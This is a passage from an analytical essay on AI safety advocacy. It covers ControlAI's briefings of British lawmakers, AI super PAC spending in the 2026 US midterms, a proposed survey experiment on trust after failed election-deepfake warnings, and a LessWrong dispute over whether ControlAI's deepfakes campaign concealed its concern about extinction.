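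About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. That is a high rate for such an unusual cause, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. ControlAI's staff also found that most of the lawmakers they briefed had never heard of superintelligence or the argument that it might cause extinction. These lawmakers could not have lost faith in that argument before hearing it, so the failed election warnings may have mattered little in Parliament because few people there connected them with catastrophic risk.

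The best evidence that some lawmakers took the risk seriously is an amendment that a cross-party group of MPs proposed to a government cybersecurity bill in March 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, a power much like the one Miotti had proposed in *Taking control*. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence, but debates there are frequent and rarely lead to legislation.

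Ministers, by contrast, held at least 530 meetings on AI over roughly the same period with companies and others who favoured the industry, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza and the co-author. The difference shows who had access to the government, and it would have been much the same if every election warning had come true.

### AI safety in the 2026 midterms

The American midterms were the first elections in which both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily. By July, AI-focused super PACs had put $43.3 million into congressional races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules and gets most of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent $23.5 million. Groups affiliated with Public First, which favours regulation,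 had spent $16.6 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit related to Public First.

Their most expensive contest was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $23 million attacking or supporting him. He came second in the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law, so the result was hardly a rejection of AI safety. An early advertisement against Bores claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation, an argument that doesn't depend on whether anyone's warnings had proved wrong.

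Both networks also spent in other states, including Texas. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told WYSU that the super PACs were largely trying to send a message to other candidates, and that whichever side won would use its victories as a threat. Such victories might frighten politicians, but they would be weak evidence of whether voters believed in catastrophic AI risk.

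AI safety advocates had gained some unlikely allies. Ben Cumming of FLI pointed out that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed a declaration that called for keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. As with the deepfakes coalition in 2024, many of these allies did not share the advocates' worst fears. But the willingness of people who had publicly disagreed about almost everything else to appear beside FLI, which is best known for warning about extinction, suggests that it had not become an embarrassment.

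### How to measure the damage

None of these polls, campaigns or elections isolates the effect of the failed election warnings. The polls measure belief in the danger but not trust in the people who warn about it. They also don't record whether respondents remember the 2023 warnings or whom they blame for them.

A survey experiment could measure all of this. Researchers would first ask participants what they remembered about AI and the 2024 elections, and who had made the predictions. They would then randomly divide them into four groups:

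- One reads nothing about elections.
- One reads an accurate account of the warnings and what happened, with the warnings attributed to AI safety advocates.
- One reads the same account, with the warnings attributed to governments, companies and the press.
- One reads about a prediction by AI safety advocates that came true.

All participants would then estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, rate their trust in several named organisations, and choose between policies. The attributions would have to use real quotations so that nobody was misled about who had predicted what. If the second group became more sceptical than the third, the forecaster's identity would matter. If both became equally sceptical, the public would be treating everyone who warns about AI as one group, and FLI and ControlAI would be losing credibility because of predictions that Marcus and the World Economic Forum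 had made.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall from YouGov's 45%, researchers would need about 4,300 people in each group, or roughly 17,000 in total. That is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, but fewer than YouGov questioned in April 2023. The experiment would measure how people react to being reminded of the failure, so it would overstate the damage among the many who had forgotten it. Answers to the memory questions would show how many people had forgotten. YouGov could also check whether any of its panel members answered the extinction question both before and after the 2024 election and, if so, compare how opinions changed among those who remembered the warnings and among everyone else.

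## The dispute among AI safety advocates over the deepfakes campaign

In February 2026, two critics on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about extinction, questioned whether ControlAI believed the warnings in its deepfakes campaign and whether it was giving its real reason for them. Such doubts can make people distrust an advocate who has made no false predictions. Another participant in the argument described both critics as ControlAI's allies.

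The argument broke out under Alfour's (2026) post *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, in which he complained that most AI safety organisations avoid telling politicians and the public about extinction. By "the Spectre" he meant a pattern he thought had developed over a decade, in which people who feared sounding extreme kept finding respectable things to do instead, such as technical research or policy work that left extinction out. He mentioned in passing that ControlAI had once campaigned on deepfakes.

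### The charge against the campaign

The first critic, whom another commenter called David, was glad that ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes. He thought advocates who concentrate on current issues often end up scaremongering somewhat dishonestly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the campaign misleading because it greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith. He would be surprised if its staff really thought deepfakes were very bad, and suspected that they mostly wanted to slow down AI. He added that if AI posed no risk of extinction, substantial regulation of it because of deepfakes would obviously not be worthwhile.

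Habryka presented the part of the charge about what ControlAI's staff privately believed as a guess. Those beliefs are much harder to establish than what ControlAI published, which anyone can check.

### Alfour's reply

Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He restated the campaign page's claims in the more careful style that LessWrong readers expect. He said that deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier, and that people use them to make pornography of others without their consent, which most of the public finds abhorrent. He added that deepfakes are so easy to make that they were bound to become common once capable models were public. He told Habryka that anyone who wanted the full arguments should have read the policy report, and asked which words had exaggerated the danger. He also pointed out that Habryka had his contact details but had never sent him a case against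 the campaign.

Alfour was right about the arguments. ControlAI's policy page addressed objections about satire, watermarks and Photoshop, and Miotti and Wasil went into much more detail in their paper. The harms were also real. Miotti and Wasil cited, among other cases, more than 100 deepfake advertisements showing Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, some of which promoted a fraudulent investment platform. Someone spent over $15,000 to run the advertisements on Facebook, where they may have reached 400,000 people.

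Habryka had the better case on the statistics, and Alfour didn't answer it. The campaign relied too heavily on the growth figures of 400% and 3,000%. Miotti and Wasil also reported that 79% of business leaders saw deepfakes as a threat to their business, a figure from Regula, which sells identity checks. But "cherry-picked" may overstate how deliberate ControlAI was. A campaigner searching for the most alarming evidence would also have used the much larger counts of sexual deepfakes that were already public. The staff seem to have repeated striking numbers without examining them closely.

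The clearest overstatement on the campaign page was about watermarks. Miotti and Wasil quoted researchers who thought watermarks would "likely not be able to resist attacks from a determined adversary", but ControlAI told the public that it was "simply impossible" to make a watermark that AI could not easily remove. The researchers had good grounds for their pessimism, but ControlAI dropped both the "likely" and the reference to a determined adversary. It also used the claim to dismiss a cheaper alternative to its own proposal.

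Alfour's complaint about Habryka's silence is the weakest part of his reply, because a critic's failure to object privately doesn't make a public claim more accurate. Some of the opposing arguments were also public at the time. Kapoor and Narayanan had published their doubts about AI and election misinformation in 2023, but those doubts did not extend to sexual deepfakes, which made up most of ControlAI's case.

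### Whether a second motive makes a campaign dishonest

Alfour did not tell Habryka whether slowing AI had been one of the campaign's aims, but Leahy had already told TIME that it was. A person can want to stop sexual deepfakes and also hope that the law will help prevent something worse. To show bad faith, Habryka would have needed evidence that the people at ControlAI did not believe in the harm they were describing.

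ControlAI stopped campaigning on deepfakes in mid-2024, while they were still spreading, so they were probably never its main concern. But this is only weak evidence that it didn't take them seriously, because a very small group that fears human extinction could sensibly stop working on a lesser harm it still considers serious.

A hidden motive for a law matters more if the law would not be worth passing for its stated purpose alone. Let *D* be the law's value in preventing harm from deepfakes, *C* its cost, and *X* its value as a step towards preventing an AI catastrophe.

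- If *D* is greater than *C*, a lawmaker who cares only about deepfakes should support the law anyway. Hearing about *X* would not change the decision.
- If *C* is greater than *D* but less than *D* + *X*, the law is worth passing only because of the reason that the lawmaker has not heard. An advocate who knows this and talks only about deepfakes is misleading the lawmaker, even if every statement about deepfakes is true.

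Habryka thought that *D* was less than *C* and offered to persuade Alfour, who invited him to try. Neither gave an estimate in the exchange. Miotti and Wasil's paper doesn't settle the matter either. They responded to objections about free speech, watermarking and existing laws, but did not discuss how much their proposed duties would burden developers and users.

The answer probably differs by duty. Keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data is fairly cheap and prevents an obvious harm. Habryka's suspicion is most plausible for the checks on cloud companies' customers, which make much more sense for advanced AI than for deepfakes.

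### What each reader could have known

ControlAI's defenders can point out that its wider aims were public. How easily someone could discover them depended on what that person read:

| Reader in early 2024 | What they could learn about the link to extinction |
|---|---|
| Visitor to ControlAI's campaign page | Nothing |
| Lawmaker reading the statement for signature | Nothing, unless they looked up ControlAI's earlier work |
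| Reader of Miotti and Wasil's paper | A reference to another paper with "extinction risks" in its title |
| Reader of Leahy's interview in TIME | The whole strategy, but not Leahy's connection with ControlAI |

The last row weakens the best evidence for openness. TIME introduced Leahy as the chief executive of Conjecture, and ControlAI did not come up in the interview. Readers therefore learned that someone planned to use deepfakes as a first step, but not that the group lobbying British MPs belonged to the same circle. Miotti and Wasil's readers also had to look for the information, because the conclusion cites the extinction paper only by its authors and year, and the title appears only in the list of references.

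People who already followed AI safety could easily work this out. The lawmakers ControlAI was asking to act were much less likely to. ControlAI's staff may have explained their wider worries in meetings that have no public record.

At least some signatories don't seem to have minded once they knew. Ben Lake, Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne of Ladyton backed ControlAI's deepfakes statement and are also listed as supporters of its later statement on superintelligence. Alex Sobel, who drafted the amendment on emergency shutdowns of AI systems, had also signed the deepfakes statement. This is mildly reassuring, but lawmakers who felt misled could have ignored ControlAI's next email.

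The Future of Life Institute was a little more open about its purpose. The subtitle of its American deepfakes project, "Holding AI Developers Accountable", showed whom it wanted to regulate. The institute was already famous for its pause letter, so its allies almost certainly knew about its interest in advanced AI.

### An older quarrel, and Miotti's defence

ControlAI had faced complaints about its lack of openness before. In 2023 it campaigned against responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger precautions as their models become more capable. An employee of the Alignment Research Center, founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, objected that the people behind ControlAI were anonymous. The employee also compared ControlAI's distorted images of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a political attack ad. ControlAI's website later named Miotti as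 its director.

The dispute resumed later in 2026, when a critic called ControlAI's leaders "quite consistently deceptive" and accused them of deliberately blurring extinction with other issues. Miotti replied that the leaders had talked about extinction for years and were among the first to do so regularly in the mainstream media. He complained that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years and asked for specific examples with sources.

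Miotti listed eleven times that ControlAI's leaders had spoken or written publicly about the danger. In September 2023, for instance, Leahy addressed the House of Lords about it. In October 2024 Miotti published a plan for preventing superintelligence, and he, Leahy and Alfour published *The Compendium*, a guide to the risk of extinction.

Miotti's list is good evidence that the leaders did not hide their beliefs in general. But it contains nothing between October 2023 and October 2024, a gap that covers the entire deepfakes campaign. Miotti said it gave only a few examples, and he could have added Leahy's interview with TIME, but the list doesn't address the narrower complaint that ControlAI left its main concern out of what it gave lawmakers in those months. Miotti also pointed to ControlAI's homepage and to the many lawmakers who now support a statement that mentions extinction, but both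 are evidence of how the group behaves today rather than during the campaign.

### Why ControlAI began to talk about extinction directly

In his post, Alfour said ControlAI ran its early campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", a reason Leahy had not mentioned to TIME. The group ran short campaigns on the 2023 AI summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, and talked about extinction along with many other things. It then raised enough money for a long campaign on superintelligence. Alfour didn't explain whether the short campaigns had impressed donors or were all that the group could afford.

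According to Alfour, even with more money, ControlAI at first tried conventional advocacy and could not tell how much difference it had made. It then adopted what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan, which it dates from March 2025. Under the plan, staff email lawmakers they have never met, brief them in person about extinction and ask for their public support.

Alfour says that before ControlAI began the plan, experts warned it that politicians could not hear about extinction, and some told it to focus on current issues. The plan rests on a different view of why politicians had not acted. Alfour now thinks persuading them is the easiest step, since hardly anyone wants to die. In his experience, the hard part is getting lawmakers' attention and informing them of the danger.

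ControlAI also came to think that support based on concerns other than extinction would be of little use. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that a ban on superintelligence would require countries to give up economic and military advantages. They expect that governments would be tempted by half-measures, and that only people who understood that survival was at stake would hold out for more. They write that a vague dislike of AI is not enough and can sometimes do harm. By this reasoning, a lawmaker who opposed AI because of deepfakes might have been satisfied with a law against deepfakes.

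The new approach is also easier to measure. Once ControlAI had a growing list of supporters, it began counting public declarations in which lawmakers it had briefed mentioned extinction from AI or the need to prevent superintelligence. In Britain it had counted 21 by the time Miotti and colleagues published their plan. These declarations are better evidence of what lawmakers believe than signatures on somebody else's statement, because they are in the lawmakers' own words.

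It is less clear that directness attracts more support. Dozens of British legislators backed the deepfakes campaign in about half a year, so ControlAI could get signatures with either approach. The difference is that people who sign the later statement know what ControlAI is worried about.

### What the critics accepted and rejected

Neither David nor Habryka wanted ControlAI to return to deepfakes. David agreed with Alfour that any expert who had recommended the subject was wrong. But he did not accept that ControlAI's new method had proved better than other people's work, or that those who chose other work were morally at fault. He noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots that month, so a few dozen signatures on a statement critical of AI might not mean much.

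He also found a weakness in Alfour's attack on organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The only speech about superintelligence that David found by an MP who supported ControlAI was Ben Lake's, and it relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which does that kind of testing. Another commenter, who welcomed ControlAI's results, similarly argued that politicians are easier to convince when researchers can show them what has already gone wrong.

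Others in the thread were more impressed. The executive director of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, praised the results, and one commenter who had seen the approach as a desperate last resort now thought it more likely to work. A sceptic replied that information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but politicians would need persuading to pass a law that cost companies a lot of money. Alfour conceded that there were still no laws, only statements.

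The most damaging argument against the deepfakes campaign comes from Alfour. He wrote that many people think AI policy workers who believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they don't make that belief "abundantly clear". He criticised Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, for leaving extinction out of a report on AI trends. By that standard, ControlAI's statement on deepfakes was dishonest too. Alfour partly accepted this when he included the campaign in his account of how ControlAI had "engaged with The Spectre". He told David that the passage was about not running more campaigns like it, but he would not call the campaign misleading.

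ControlAI responded better to a later complaint about exaggeration. In the original title of their plan, Miotti and colleagues gave a 10% chance of banning superintelligence with $50 million a year. Readers objected that the figure came mostly from gut feeling, as acknowledged in a footnote. One of the group explained that two of them had separately guessed close to 10%, and they changed the title. A reader who had voted against the post then changed his vote.

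### Arguments for and against directness

The direct approach also has risks. One commenter on the same plan argued that warning powerful people about AI had already backfired, because Elon Musk's fear of it helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Politicians who learn how powerful AI could become may decide that their country should build it first. A defender of the plan replied that entrepreneurs and researchers had just kept doing their usual jobs, while democratic governments make decisions more collectively and should be more cautious. If the commenter is right, a deepfakes campaign has an advantage that Leahy did not mention to TIME, because it can win rules for developers without advertising AI as a source of power.

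Some American groups are trying a new entry point, opposition to data centres. Another commenter described a growing coalition that opposes them as a means to an end. The commenter expected it to slow AI somewhat, but preferred ControlAI's focus on its real goal. Miotti wrote that ControlAI limits its message to superintelligence partly because it doesn't want to join a general movement against technology. Groups that oppose data centres mainly to slow AI will face the question Habryka put to ControlAI, because residents worried about their electricity bills may want to know why these groups have joined them.
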